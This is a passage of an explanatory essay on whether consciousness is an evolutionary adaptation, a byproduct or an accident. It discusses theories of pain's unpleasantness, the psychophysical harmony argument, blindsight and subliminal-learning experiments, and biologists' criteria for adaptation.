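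Mørch's principle also covers only what pain makes us *try* to do. To explain why the hand actually moves, she has to assume that efforts usually succeed, though she suggests that efforts may have powers of their own. Wright (2024), in *Phenomenal Powers or a Power of the Self?*, defends James but thinks Mørch's account is unsatisfactory as it stands and must be supplemented with certain causal powers of the self. This makes the theory more complicated, since it now needs selves that can act as well as feelings that can. Someone who accepts causal closure will also want to know how a self moves an arm that nerve cells are already moving.

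### Learning to dislike pain

Zietsch instead proposes that sensations are neither good nor bad in themselves, and that we learn to interpret them as good or bad. In a standard experiment, an animal that gets a shock whenever a red light comes on soon avoids the light. Zietsch thinks pain is like the red light. From very early in life, the sensation we call pain accompanies injury, which evolution has already equipped us to avoid, so we learn to interpret the sensation as bad. On this view, to feel that a sensation is unpleasant is to experience it under this interpretation.

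To show that interpretation matters, he suggests pressing a fingernail into your palm until it hurts a little. This isn't very unpleasant, but the same sensation would be more so if you felt it in your eyeball with no explanation. Nervousness can likewise feel bad before a speech and good before a date. His account also covers experiences that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant. We hear musical notes as higher or lower, but we don't see colours as forming a scale of that kind. Pitch roughly tracks the size of whatever makes the sound, and we control it in our own voices, so we have many chances to learn the order of pitches and no comparable chances to learn one for colours.

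Learning can change how animals react to painful things. In Ivan Pavlov's laboratory, dogs that got food after electric shocks to the skin stopped struggling and began to salivate when the shock came. But they struggled at first, and newborn babies are a problem for Zietsch for the same reason. When a nurse pricks a baby's heel for a blood test, often within days of birth, the baby cries, grimaces and pulls the foot away. Babies also grimace at bitter tastes and relax at sweet ones. They have had very little time to learn which sensations go with harm, and they were never pricked in the womb.

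Zietsch could reply that learning may start before birth, or that a single experience may be enough. He could also say that the crying is an inborn response to the injury, and that the sensation becomes unpleasant only later. No observation of the baby's behaviour would refute this last reply, but it implies that a baby's first injury isn't unpleasant, even if the baby screams, and most people will find that difficult to accept. An adult with a first kidney stone has never learned that this sensation goes with harm, yet finds it dreadful straight away. Zietsch would have to say that the sensation is similar enough to earlier pains for the earlier learning to apply.

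Even if he is right about learning, his theory explains how unpleasantness gets attached to the right sensations, but not why the attitude that drives avoidance feels the way it does. Selection couldn't explain that either. He points out that a person can interpret a virus as bad without feeling bad, so we can still ask why interpreting a *sensation* as something to avoid makes the experience awful rather than delightful.

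### Harmony and God

In *Psychophysical Harmony*, Brian Cutter and Dustin Crummett argue that the match between our feelings and what helps or harms us is evidence for God. They first assume that dualism is true and that physical causes are enough to produce everything we do, though they argue that neither assumption is essential. On these assumptions, injury produces a brain state that makes us avoid its cause, and a law of nature links that state with pain, which gives us a *reason* to avoid it. The law could have linked the state with pleasure instead, in which case we would "cower from pleasurable experiences and happily inflict pain on our loved ones". Evolution can't explain why the law links it with pain, since evolution has no influence on the laws of nature. A good God would want creatures whose feelings make sense of their actions, so harmony is much more likely if such a God exists.

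Cutter and Crummett also find harmony between experience and behaviour beyond pleasure and pain. When someone's brain prepares the hands to grasp a ball, the person sees something round, though the laws linking brains to experience might have produced a triangle or random static. When people say what they are feeling, they are usually right. Goff has raised a similar problem about thoughts, assuming that thinking has a feel of its own. Someone who goes to the fridge for a beer usually also consciously thinks there is beer in the fridge and consciously wants to drink it, but he might have had thoughts that made no sense of the trip. Goff mentions several possible explanations, including God, laws of nature that favour what is valuable, and a basic capacity of agents to respond to reasons. Cutter and Crummett allow that the evidence may fit theism and Nagel's idea that nature tends toward valuable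 outcomes equally well.

One way to resist is to deny that pain is bad in itself. If pain is bad only because we dislike it or avoid it, it is no coincidence that what we avoid is bad. Cutter and Crummett reply that if the dislike is itself felt, we can ask why that feeling goes with avoidance. If the dislike is only behaviour, then a mind without a body that had exactly the same experience as a torture victim would not be having a bad experience, which they find unbelievable. But physicalists needn't accept that such a mind is possible, so the example will mostly persuade people who already doubt physicalism.

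The idea that there are many universes with different laws doesn't help explain why pleasures go with what helps us and pains with what harms us. It might explain why our universe allows life, because nobody would exist to notice one that didn't. But as Mørch points out, a universe where pain and pleasure had swapped places would still contain people to notice it, though they would be miserable.

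Mørch thinks phenomenal powers explain the harmony of pleasure and pain without God. She also doubts that good fortune needs a special explanation. If someone wins the lottery ten times in a row, we suspect cheating because a cheat would *want* to win. Once we have ruled out cheating, we can attribute the wins to luck, unless we know of some other process that would favour that person's numbers. Those who reject theism on other grounds, such as the amount of suffering in the world, could similarly attribute the harmony to luck. On the two-system estimate, they would have to accept a coincidence with a probability of about 1 in 9. The other kinds of harmony would make the coincidence less likely, but perhaps not by much, since a single law giving experience the same structure as the information the brain is using would produce many of them.

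The suffering also raises a difficulty for the theistic argument itself. If physical causes are enough to produce everything we do, as Cutter and Crummett assume at the start, injured animals would protect themselves just as well without feeling pain. A God who chose the laws could have kept the pleasures and left out the pain without making any animal less safe. Theists can reply that it is better to flee for a felt reason than to find oneself running without one. That may be true when the pain is slight, but it is much harder to believe when someone is burning to death and can't get away.

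## What people and animals can do without awareness

If consciousness is useful, people who lose it should get worse at something. Researchers can't remove all feeling from a healthy person to test this, so they study people who keep acting after losing awareness of everything for a minute or two, or of half of what is in front of them. They also flash pictures too briefly for anyone to notice and look for the pictures' effects. In this research, "awareness" nearly always means what people can say they noticed, or what an animal's choices suggest it noticed.

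### Seizures

In what neurologists used to call complex partial seizures, people can go on driving or playing the piano but seem unable to make new plans. This suggests that we need consciousness for whatever isn't routine. But the seizures fit another explanation just as well. As Robinson, Maley and Piccinini point out in *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?*, the seizure might disturb something that consciousness and planning both depend on. A power cut similarly turns off the lights and lets the fridge warm up, though the fridge doesn't depend on the lights.

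It isn't certain that these people feel nothing. They often remember nothing afterwards, but someone who felt everything and formed no memories would also report remembering nothing. This equally weakens both the evidence that planning needs consciousness and the evidence that playing the piano doesn't. Robinson and his co-authors take the cases from philosophers' papers of 1989 and 1996, not from experiments designed to answer the question.

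### Blindsight

The best-known evidence began with a monkey called Helen. The psychologist Larry Weiskrantz had removed her primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, and she seemed completely blind. Humphrey, then his student, thought she might still use an older route from the eye to the midbrain, the one frogs see with. He sat with her and offered her treats for any attempt to use her eyes. Within a week she was reaching for a small flashing light, and seven years later she could run around an arena full of obstacles and pick peanuts off the floor. But she remained unsure of herself, and when frightened she stumbled about as if in the dark.

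Weiskrantz studied a man known as DB, who said he saw nothing in half of his visual field after an operation on his visual cortex. When Weiskrantz pressed him to guess, DB could say where an object was and what shape it had, which surprised him. Weiskrantz called this ability blindsight.

Humphrey thinks DB's case shows what feeling is for. DB didn't regard the seeing as his own, and Humphrey infers that an animal without any sensations would have no sense of self. In his view, sensations made our ancestors matter to themselves, and then led them to see that others had selves too. But DB also had no access to anything that could explain why his guesses were right, which may be why he didn't regard the seeing as his own. Someone who keeps winning at roulette has sensations but doesn't take credit for the wins either.

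Patients with blindsight also perform much worse on visual tasks than healthy people. In *Functions of Consciousness* (2008), Seth warns against treating this difference as a measure of what consciousness adds. Damage to the visual cortex deprives the brain of much of its information about the scene, so we should expect worse performance whether or not the missing visual experience had a function.

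It is also unclear how many of these patients experience nothing. Kronemer, Gobo and colleagues (2025), in *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing*, asked eight people who were partly blind after brain damage to press a key whenever they saw *or sensed* a target, however faintly. All eight reported something in the blind area at least a few times, and four did so on more than a tenth of trials. One of these four "could sense there was movement" but saw nothing. Another said the images were "incomplete like a bad signal". A patient like that might well answer no to "Did you see it?" and then guess correctly from a faint impression.

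Kronemer and his colleagues also recorded pupil size, blinks and tiny eye movements, looking for a sign of awareness that doesn't depend on what patients say. The eye responses matched the reports in seven of the eight patients. Images in the blind area produced a response in all four patients who often noticed something there, and in only one of the four who rarely did. A simple denial of seeing is therefore weak evidence that someone felt nothing. But the experiment doesn't show that blindsight is always faint conscious vision, because nobody asked the four who rarely noticed anything to guess.

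### Blindsight in animals

Monkeys can't say whether they saw something, so experimenters compare two tasks. In the first, a monkey is rewarded for finding a target, or for giving a "nothing there" response when there isn't one. Monkeys missing the visual cortex on one side give that response even when a target appears on their blind side. In the second task, that response isn't available, and they find the target. Eye movements also suggest that monkeys with this damage aren't aware of what appears on their blind side. In *Visual instrumental learning in blindsight monkeys*, a signal appeared when monkeys found the place they were searching for. They stopped looking when the signal was on their good side, but seemed to carry on searching when it was on their blind side.

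Blindsight is much cruder soon after V1 damage. Sepe, Panormita and colleagues (2026), in *Early postlesional visuomotor capacity after V1 damage in the macaque*, tested two macaques three to four weeks after surgery. The monkeys rarely looked toward targets that appeared on the blind side without warning. They tried more often when a central dot vanished just as the target appeared, a cue to look somewhere, but most of their eye movements were late or started in the wrong direction. They also showed some of the same tendency to look toward the blind side when there was no target.

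Bhatla, Cheong and colleagues (2026) describe what they call the first mouse model of blindsight in *Acute requirement for the hippocampus in putatively conscious vision*. Their mice learned to run toward large black-and-white targets in a virtual corridor. When there was one target on a side and another in the middle, only the side target earned a reward, so running to the middle was in effect a report that there was no side target. After surgery on the left visual cortex, 14 of 16 mice missed most targets on the right and ran to the middle instead. But when the right-hand target was the only one, eight of those 14 ran to it significantly more often than their general habit of turning right would explain. Bhatla and colleagues say about 60 per cent of patients who lose conscious vision through this kind of damage have blindsight, close to the proportion in the mice.

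A mouse might behave like this if it saw the target on the right only dimly and preferred the clearer target. To test this, the experimenters dimmed the target for healthy mice until they too ran to the middle. When a dim target then appeared alone, these mice did no better than when no target appeared, so dimness alone didn't produce the pattern.

Temporarily suppressing the hippocampus, a part of the brain known mainly for its role in memory, made mice lose what Bhatla and his colleagues call "putatively" conscious vision. They say "putatively" because nobody has direct access to what a mouse experiences. People with lasting damage to the hippocampus don't report going blind, and the researchers suggest that other areas take over its work in the weeks after the injury.

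### Learning that one thing predicts another

For a while, conditioning seemed to offer a more precise answer about what consciousness is for. An experimenter plays a tone and then blows a puff of air at a person's eye, and after enough repetitions the person blinks at the tone. In delay conditioning, the tone is still playing when the puff comes. In trace conditioning, the tone stops before the puff, so the brain has to keep some trace of it during the gap.

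Several early studies found that people learned across the gap between the tone and the puff only if they had noticed that the tone predicted the puff. In 1998 Robert Clark and Larry Squire reported that patients with damage to the hippocampus learned normally without a gap but failed to learn with one. *A neural model of normal and abnormal learning and memory consolidation* quotes their conclusion that trace conditioning "requires the acquisition and retention of conscious knowledge". This evidence suggests that consciousness allows an animal to connect events separated in time.

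Later work has undermined the contrast between the two kinds of conditioning. According to *In the Blink of an Eye*, the psychologists Peter Lovibond and David Shanks argued that the studies of unaware delay conditioning had measured awareness badly and so underestimated it. *The role of contingency awareness in single-cue human eyeblink conditioning* reports an experiment in which the connection between the signal and the puff was disguised from 166 people. Those who noticed the connection learned much better than those who didn't, whether or not there was a gap between the signal and the puff.

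Newer studies of fear support the same conclusion. Pavlov, Menger and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency awareness shapes neural responses in fear conditioning*, played people a word and then made one of their fingers vibrate. Animal words normally went with one hand and clothing words with the other, and a loud noise followed whenever the pairing was wrong. Interviews afterwards showed that 50 people had worked this out and 31 hadn't. Only those 50 showed signs of learning in recordings of their brain activity. The paper also cites a meta-analysis of thirty studies that found no compelling evidence that people learn fear without noticing what predicts the unpleasant event.

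Before any noise came, the two groups already differed in brain rhythms associated with attention. Those who noticed the rule may have been paying more attention, which would help with both noticing and learning. The rule was also complicated, so a simpler kind of fear learning might still happen without awareness.

For the evolutionary question, it matters more that the 31 unaware people still had feelings. They heard the words, felt the vibrations and presumably disliked the noise, but they didn't know how these things went together. So experiments on this sort of awareness can show that it helps to know what predicts what, but they don't compare an animal that feels with one that doesn't.

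### Learning from rewards one cannot see coming

Hiding the signal itself comes closer to removing a feeling. Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues (2008), in *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, flashed abstract symbols for a thirtieth or a twentieth of a second, with a scrambled pattern before and after each one so that people couldn't see it. One symbol meant that a risky response would win a pound, another that it would lose a pound and a third that it would do neither. The 20 participants followed their intuition, and by the end they chose correctly 63 per cent of the time. When shown two of the hidden symbols and asked whether these matched, participants were right 48 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. When they later saw the symbols in plain view, they preferred the ones that had gone with winning.

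This looked like good evidence that people can unconsciously learn what is worth pursuing. Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015), in *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, also found the effect, but only when people attended to the place where the hidden symbol appeared.

Other attempts have failed. Skora, Yeomans and colleagues (2020), in *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans*, repeated the task in a more sensitive form. They then tried a version that hid the symbols differently, let symbol, action and reward overlap in time, and replaced money with an appetising reward. Both experiments found evidence against learning. FORRT's *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to replicate the original study, a failure from 2023.

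Skora, Scott and Jocham (2024), in *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding*, measured how well people told good symbols from bad ones on a scale where 0 means not at all. People scored 2.90 when they could see the symbols and 0.03 when the symbols were hidden. The results with hidden symbols were about 17 times more probable if nobody had learned anything than if people had learned as much as the experimenters expected. Even after people had learned which visible symbols to approach, they responded to the same symbols at random once the experimenters hid them.

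Habits may depend on consciously seeing the cue, even though we often carry them out without thinking. In *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception*, Höhmann, Jocham and Skora (2025) trained people for 400 trials to accept or refuse pictures of ice cream according to the symbol that came with them, then changed which ice creams were worth having. When people could see the symbols, the old habit led them to make mistakes. When they couldn't, the 75 people in the analysis did no better than chance and showed no leaning toward the habit.

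The evidence now favours the studies that failed to find the effect, although Lina Skora has worked on most of them. The disagreement is partly over what counts as unseen. In the 2008 study, participants' ability to tell the hidden symbols apart measured 0.08, give or take 0.20, which leaves room for a little awareness in some of them. Skora and her colleagues discarded every trial on which a person judged the symbol's shape correctly with any confidence, even a hunch. Critics could say that this also discards unconscious knowledge, because unconscious knowledge might produce exactly that kind of hunch.

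If the failures hold up, awareness matters for learning much simpler than the unlimited associative learning that Ginsburg and Jablonka treat as the mark of consciousness. Unseen things could still influence us. *Replicating the unconscious working memory effect* (2026), a multi-laboratory study, concludes that people can briefly hold unseen items in mind, and do so better when their perceptual sensitivity is higher. Pedale, Karampela and Eriksson (2025), in *No Selective Attentional Shift despite Prefrontal Activation during a Working-Memory Task*, also found above-chance memory for unseen items, but only when an earlier cue had pointed people to the correct side. When the cue was wrong, people couldn't redirect their attention to an item they hadn't seen.

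These experiments hid the symbol but not the reward, so participants saw whether they had won and presumably enjoyed winning. The experiments therefore hardly test theories that animals use pleasure and pain to judge what is worth doing. A better test would use a reward that people can't feel. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, a review of research on pain in fish, describes an experiment in which former opioid addicts pressed a lever for doses of morphine so small that they said they couldn't feel them. If they were right, something can reward a person without the person enjoying it. But they had learned the task from instructions, so the result doesn't show that people can learn something new from an unfelt reward.

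### Going against a reflex

Awareness also seems to matter when people have to avoid the response that comes naturally. In one experiment that Seth describes, people see a word such as "reason" and then have to complete "rea" to make any *other* word. They usually manage this if they noticed the first word, but tend to write "reason" if it flashed by too fast for them to notice. Seth also gives the philosopher David Rosenthal's reply that people who don't know they saw the word have no reason to avoid it, so as far as they know, they are following the instructions.

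Ben-Haim, Dal Monte and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling perceptual awareness from nonconscious processing in rhesus monkeys*, used the same idea with animals that can't describe what they see. A monkey had to look at a circle that appeared on the left or right of a screen. Just before, a square appeared on the opposite side for either 400 or 17 milliseconds. When the square lasted 400 milliseconds, the monkeys learned that the circle would come on the other side and looked there faster than with no square at all. When it lasted 17 milliseconds, it drew their attention to the wrong side and slowed them down. People who did the task showed the same pattern, and said they had seen the 400-millisecond square but not the 17-millisecond one. Ben-Haim and his colleagues take this as strong support for "functional human-like visual awareness" in animals.

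Opposite effects are stronger evidence than a weaker version of the same effect, because a square that was merely harder to see might have helped a little. Gutfreund (2024), in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, still considers the argument circular. He says the only reason to think that the long square produces a felt experience in monkeys is that it does so in people who behave the same way, and whether similar behaviour means similar feeling is the question at issue. He suggests that the difference may lie in signal strength. A sudden flash attracts attention by reflex, and a signal has to be strong enough to enter working memory before it can override the reflex. The long square was on the screen more than twenty times as long as the short one.

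An experimenter can avoid this difference in strength by using signals so faint that an animal sometimes notices them and sometimes doesn't. A 2020 study did this with crows, and the activity of certain nerve cells matched what each crow indicated it had seen. Gutfreund objects that this activity may reflect only the crow's decision that something was there. He concludes that no experiment can settle whether animals are conscious, because we can observe only behaviour and brain activity.

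### Whether any experiment could isolate feeling

People who are unaware of something can't describe it, plan around it or reason about it. Their difficulties may therefore come from losing this access, whether or not they have also lost the experience, as Block warned about blindsight. An epiphenomenalist can accept every result above and attribute the benefits to the brain processes that underlie awareness. Seth adds that when someone reports no experience, the experience may be absent or the person may be unable to access it. To find out what being conscious adds to a piece of information, he says, we would have to remove whatever makes it conscious and leave everything else it does intact. He thinks this is unlikely to be possible in anything as interconnected as a brain.

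Some experiments don't ask their subjects to report what they see. In *A new no-report paradigm reveals that face cells encode both consciously perceived and suppressed stimuli*, the researchers showed people a face in one eye and an object, such as a taco, in the other. People shown two pictures this way see first one and then the other, although the pictures stay the same. Each picture contained a small spot that kept jumping, and people followed the spot in whichever picture they were seeing. The researchers could tell which picture that was from eye movements alone, 93 per cent of the time on average. They also used the method on monkeys that had never learned to report what they saw. The method is an improvement because the pictures no longer differ in strength and nobody has to press a button. But people who follow a spot with their eyes are using what they see, so they still have access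 to it.

Another approach is to look for feeling that goes beyond access, meaning beyond what people can report or use. If letters flash up in three rows of four, people can name only about four of them. But if a tone just after the flash tells them which row to name, they can name most of any row, which suggests that they briefly retained nearly all the letters. Some philosophers and psychologists conclude that we see more than we can access. Comay, Solovey and Barttfeld (2025), in *Iconic versus working memory metacognition to evaluate the richness of perception*, tested this by comparing how well people could judge their own accuracy for these fleeting memories and for ordinary short-term ones. They reasoned that if the fleeting memories are just as accessible to consciousness, people should judge them equally well. But this is still a test of access, and even if we do feel more than we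 can use, the unused part is unlikely to help explain what feeling is good for.

To test whether feeling has a use, researchers would need to compare two people with equal access to the same information, only one of whom feels it. In 2006 Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham came close with healthy volunteers. They found two ways of masking a shape that left people equally good at identifying it but not equally likely to say they had seen it. A design like this could show what else changes when people are more likely to report seeing something, such as whether they plan better. But reporting that they saw the shape also depends on access, in this case to information about how good their view of it was.

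Bhatla and his colleagues recommend comparing cases in which behaviour stays the same while experience changes. This is sensible for finding the parts of the brain that produce experience, but it can't show what experience does for an animal, because if behaviour is identical, there is no advantage for selection to favour.

To make further progress, researchers would need a well-supported theory of which brain process is the feeling, or produces it, and which one makes information available. They could then disturb only the first. If people became worse at learning or deciding as a result, a physicalist could say that feeling helps us do these things, while an epiphenomenalist would credit the brain process that produces the feeling. If people lost only the inclination to say that their experiences felt like something, that would be the best evidence so far for the byproduct view. Pain asymbolia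 is a rough natural example of such a disturbance, but the damage that causes it isn't confined to one process.

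## How to tell an adaptation from a byproduct or an accident

Biologists often judge whether a trait is an adaptation by looking at how it is built, which species have it, how long they have had it and whether any have lost it, rather than by removing it to see what goes wrong. This evidence might help where experiments on people have not. But biologists first have to say what the trait is, which is hard for consciousness.

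### Where one trait ends and another begins

The bone at the front of the human jaw supports the teeth, so selection surely helped to keep it, but the way it juts forward may be a byproduct. Whether the chin is an adaptation therefore depends on whether "chin" means the bone or its shape. In *Adaptationism and trait individuation*, DiFrisco and Ramsey (2023) say that the problem of how to divide an organism into traits is unsolved, and show that the choice of method can determine in advance whether a trait counts as an adaptation. For example, if biologists count something as a trait only when selection shaped it, every trait is an adaptation by definition.

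On some theories, such as Veit's, valence evolved because it guides choices. Mikhalevich argues that even if these theories are right, consciousness is an adaptation only if valence and consciousness are parts of one trait. If they are separate traits, the theories explain why valence evolved, but consciousness may be a byproduct.

Whether they are one trait depends on what valence is. The philosopher Carruthers (2018) contrasts two accounts. On one, valence is a quality of the experience itself, such as the awfulness of a toothache. On the other, it is a representation of value, so the brain represents how bad something is for the animal much as it represents its distance. Carruthers prefers the representation account, and he also defends it in *On Valence* against the idea that valence is a command such as "less of this!".

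If valence is a felt quality, it cannot exist unfelt, so selection for valence was also selection for something felt. But if valence represents value, a brain could have it and feel nothing, and the feeling would need a separate explanation.

Certain sea slugs have a small circuit of nerve cells that marks what they sense as rewarding or aversive and makes them approach or withdraw. Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt, who study the origins of consciousness, suspect that the circuit has too few cells to produce feelings. But if the circuit produces valence, and valence is a felt quality, the slugs feel something however few cells it has. Mikhalevich notes that the same reasoning might imply that bacteria are conscious, since they also approach some things and avoid others. A defender of the felt-quality account could say that slugs and bacteria have only an unfelt substitute for valence, but that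 would be another case of an unfelt process doing what feeling is supposed to do.

Even the felt-quality account doesn't guarantee that consciousness is an adaptation. Mikhalevich asks us to imagine that every feather is blue because of some quirk of development, though birds would fly just as well with red ones. In the same way, valence might always be felt even if the feeling contributed nothing. The comparison is not exact, because a feather's shape and stiffness explain flight, whereas on the felt-quality account valence is nothing more than its felt quality. Someone who still thinks the feeling does nothing has to attribute valence's effects to the underlying brain process. That is the exclusion argument again, and evidence about slugs and feathers can't settle it.

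On the representation account, consciousness need not have remained a byproduct. Feeling might have started as a side effect of representing value and later become useful in complicated decisions, much as feathers became useful for flight. Feeling could have become useful only if it has effects.

Psychologists have looked for unfelt valence in people. A bad mood that someone hasn't noticed can still make them judge others harshly. But people may feel a mood without noticing it, so the evidence fits both accounts.

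### What a byproduct explanation has to show

In *Adaptationism and the Logic of Research Questions* (2015), the philosopher of biology Elisabeth Lloyd argues that many biologists misunderstand what it means to call a trait a byproduct. She says they begin by asking what the trait is for, which allows only answers that name a function, so they call it a byproduct when they haven't found one. Lloyd would ask which evolutionary causes account for the trait. Calling it a byproduct is then a claim about causes, and it needs evidence that the way the animal inherits or develops the trait ties it to another, useful trait.

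Male nipples are the standard example of a byproduct. Female mammals need nipples to feed their young. Male and female human embryos start with the same body plan, and hormones begin to make them different at about eight weeks, when the nipples have already started to form. So men have nipples because women need them and the same early steps build both. This explanation would be doubtful if nipples first appeared long after the sexes had diverged. In male mouse embryos, hormones destroy the beginnings of the nipples, so male mice have none, which shows that evolution can break the link between the sexes.

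Men's nipples don't fade away, because selection keeps the shared steps in working order for the sake of women.

Lloyd has spent decades on a harder case, the female orgasm, which she thinks is a byproduct of selection for the male one. The tissues involved develop from the same embryonic parts in both sexes. Only about a fifth of women reliably have orgasms from intercourse, which is odd if orgasm evolved to help them conceive. A study of more than 8,000 women by Zietsch and Pekka Santtila found no genetic link between having orgasms and having more children. *The evolution of female orgasm*, a reply to Lloyd's earlier book, accepts that none of the adaptive explanations has enough evidence but interprets the data differently from Lloyd. So biologists can disagree about whether a trait is a byproduct even when they know how it develops and can ask thousands of people about it.

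Biologists know much less about how consciousness arose than about why men have nipples. Consciousness might be a byproduct of the brain's ability to predict, but nobody can explain why growing a brain that predicts should also produce feeling. Dualists can propose a law of nature that links the two, but embryologists couldn't observe that law at work as they can observe nipples forming. Biologists also can't compare a group that uses consciousness with one that merely has it, as they can compare women and men for nipples.

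We could give up too early on finding a use for consciousness. Tree frogs and glass frogs are both green, which hides them among leaves, but glass frogs get their colour by bending light rather than absorbing it. A biologist could easily have dismissed this difference as an accident before researchers found that glass frogs reflect infrared light, as leaves do, while ordinary tree frogs absorb it and stand out. This may help hide glass frogs from the pit vipers that live alongside them and hunt by sensing infrared. Lloyd admits that nobody has a definite rule for when to stop looking for a use.

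### The usual signs of selection

Biologists can rarely watch selection build a trait, so they rely on signs that it did. Each of the three explanations makes predictions about these signs:

| Sign | If consciousness is an adaptation | If it is a byproduct | If it spread by drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| It uses a lot of energy | Possible, if the benefit is greater | Possible, if the useful trait repays the cost of both | Very unlikely |
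| It has many parts that fit together | Likely, if its job is difficult | Possible, if the useful trait is complex | Very unlikely |
| It evolved several times | Likely, where animals had the same need | Likely, if the useful trait evolved several times | Unlikely |
| It has lasted for hundreds of millions of years | Likely, while it stays useful | Likely, while the useful trait lasts | Unlikely |
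| Species lose it when it stops being useful | Likely | Only if they lose the useful trait too | Loss doesn't depend on usefulness |

The signs are much more useful for ruling out drift than for distinguishing an adaptation from a byproduct. Only the sign in the last row clearly separates those two.

The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight and uses about 20 per cent of its energy at rest. Deep anaesthesia can cut the brain's energy use by roughly half, but it also disrupts a great deal of processing that nobody feels, so the reduction doesn't measure how much energy consciousness uses. If a pain is a brain process, it uses whatever energy that process uses. If epiphenomenalists are right, the feeling uses none, since only the process behind it uses energy. Selection would have preserved the brain's machinery for the work it does, whether or not anyone felt it working,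 so the energy it uses doesn't establish Veit's view that selection preserved it because consciousness was so useful.

Nichols and Grantham argue that consciousness has the layout of a complex adaptation, but that layout may belong to unfelt processing. Lloyd's list of signs of adaptation also includes precision and reliable development. As far as anyone knows, consciousness develops reliably in every healthy person. This counts against a recent accident, but a byproduct that always comes with a human brain would develop just as reliably.

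**Independent origin.** When distant lineages evolve the same thing separately, luck is a poor explanation. If the chance of a lineage becoming conscious by accident were 1 in 100, the chance for three particular lineages would be 1 in a million. Suzuki doubts that consciousness is an adaptation, but believes that vertebrates, arthropods and the group that includes octopuses each evolved their own kind of brain capable of it. Veit objects that consciousness is unlikely to have evolved repeatedly without a benefit.

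A trait that evolved several times is probably not an accident, but it could still be a byproduct. Birds, bats and insects evolved wings separately, and all their wings cast shadows. Other byproducts come from one particular design. Octopus eyes evolved separately from ours and have no blind spot, because their nerve fibres leave from behind the retina. If consciousness evolved several times, it is probably either useful in itself or, like a shadow, something that any animal with the useful trait was bound to have.

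Birds are the best-studied candidates for consciousness outside mammals. They have no layered cerebral cortex like ours, and Mikhalevich describes how anatomists long ranked their brains low on a scale topped by the human cerebrum. But crows and parrots are far cleverer than this ranking suggested. Their nerve cells are small and tightly packed, and one region, the NCL, has a similar role to our prefrontal cortex. Ruhr University Bochum's *Why Do We Have a Consciousness?* (2025) summarises a review by Gianmarco Maldarelli and Onur Güntürkün, who add that pigeons looking at an ambiguous figure switch between ways of seeing it, as people do. The two researchers conclude that consciousness doesn't require a cerebral cortex.

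Even if birds are conscious, consciousness may not have evolved separately in them. Their last common ancestor with mammals lived about 320 million years ago, and nobody knows whether it felt anything. Michel Cabanac and his colleagues trace consciousness to early reptile-like animals from about that time, in which case birds and mammals both inherited it. Ann Butler and her colleagues think it arose later, in the first birds and separately in the first mammals.

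Octopuses are more promising, because their last common ancestor with us was probably a small worm-like animal that lived more than 550 million years ago and had a simple nervous system. In 2021 the biologist Robyn Crook injected a little acid under the skin of octopuses' arms. Afterwards they avoided the chamber where this had happened, although they had liked it before. They came to prefer a chamber where they had received a local anaesthetic, whereas uninjured octopuses given the anaesthetic showed no preference. This is better evidence of suffering than flinching, because even a severed octopus arm will pull away from something harmful. But it is still evidence about what octopuses learn and choose, so it won't convince people who doubt that such behaviour requires feeling.

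Fossils suggest that some Cambrian arthropods had brains much like those of modern crabs and spiders. *How to Live in the Moment* notes that if modern arthropods are conscious, arthropod consciousness is probably more than 500 million years old. Its preservation for that long would be strong evidence against drift, but wouldn't help distinguish an adaptation from a byproduct that animals can't lose.

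The Mexican tetra, a small river fish, has relatives in dark caves that have lost their eyes. Cave embryos begin to grow eyes, which then waste away. Biologists have three explanations for the loss. By one estimate, vision uses 5 to 15 per cent of the fish's resting energy, depending on its size, so a blind fish may do better in the dark. Mutations that damaged the eyes could also have spread by drift once sight no longer mattered. The loss could also be partly a byproduct, because a genetic change that gives cave fish more taste buds and larger jaws also shrinks their eyes.

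Veit expects consciousness to disappear wherever it stops being useful, as legs did in snakes. Parasites would be a good place to look for such a loss. *Sacculina*, a relative of the barnacles, swims freely as a larva, but the adult grows through a crab's body like a root, with no legs or eyes and very little nervous system. Even if its ancestors felt anything, the adult presumably doesn't. But this doesn't help show whether consciousness was an adaptation, because *Sacculina* also lost most of its brain, and a byproduct of that brain would have disappeared with it.

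A better test would be to study a species that kept the brain process associated with feeling but no longer benefited from feeling itself. Consciousness should gradually disappear in such a species if it is an adaptation with disadvantages of its own, but remain if it is a necessary byproduct of that process. Nobody has identified a species like this, and nobody would know how to tell whether it had stopped feeling.

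### Whether to start from evolution

Mikhalevich describes the difficulty as circular. If we knew what consciousness was for, we could look for it in animals that had faced the same problems. But to find out what it was for, we would need to compare animals that have it with animals that don't, which requires a reliable way to tell which animals are conscious.

Veit starts from evolution, with his argument about the trade-offs that Cambrian animals faced. De Weerd and the philosopher Leonard Dung call this an "evolution-first" approach, but they argue in *How to Live in the Moment* that research on living people and animals has to come first.

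Their main reason is that evolutionary evidence isn't enough on its own. If someone holds that consciousness needs a certain kind of brain, and dates consciousness by the first fossils of that brain, the date can't support the theory because it came from the theory. Fossils show the shape of braincases and sometimes what an animal ate, and archaeologists find tools, but we can't learn about consciousness from any of this unless we already have a view about what consciousness does.

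De Weerd and Dung say that if Cambrian animals needed a common currency, this would show at most what valence was for. Veit accepts that an unfelt currency could have worked, but thinks a felt one was easier to evolve and more efficient. De Weerd and Dung reply that he gives no evidence for this.

De Weerd and Dung also complain that evolutionary stories are too easy to make up. Veit argues that self-awareness can't be the basic form of consciousness, partly because he sees no clear benefit in it for early animals. Humphrey proposes that understanding our own minds lets us predict what others will do. De Weerd and Dung point out that if Humphrey is right, self-awareness would be the basic form after all. Both stories are plausible, so we can't use plausibility to tell which is true.

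De Weerd repeated the criticism of Veit's method in *As Above, so Below?* (2025). Veit called this a straw man, saying that he uses human evidence too but objects to treating humans as the model. The further an animal is from us on the tree of life, the less we can learn about it from our case, and anyone who builds a theory on humans may mistake what is peculiar to us for what every conscious animal has. He also thinks a theory gains support if it explains events in the history of life. Some animals had complex senses and movements before the Cambrian but died out, and he suggests they lacked a good way of evaluating their options.

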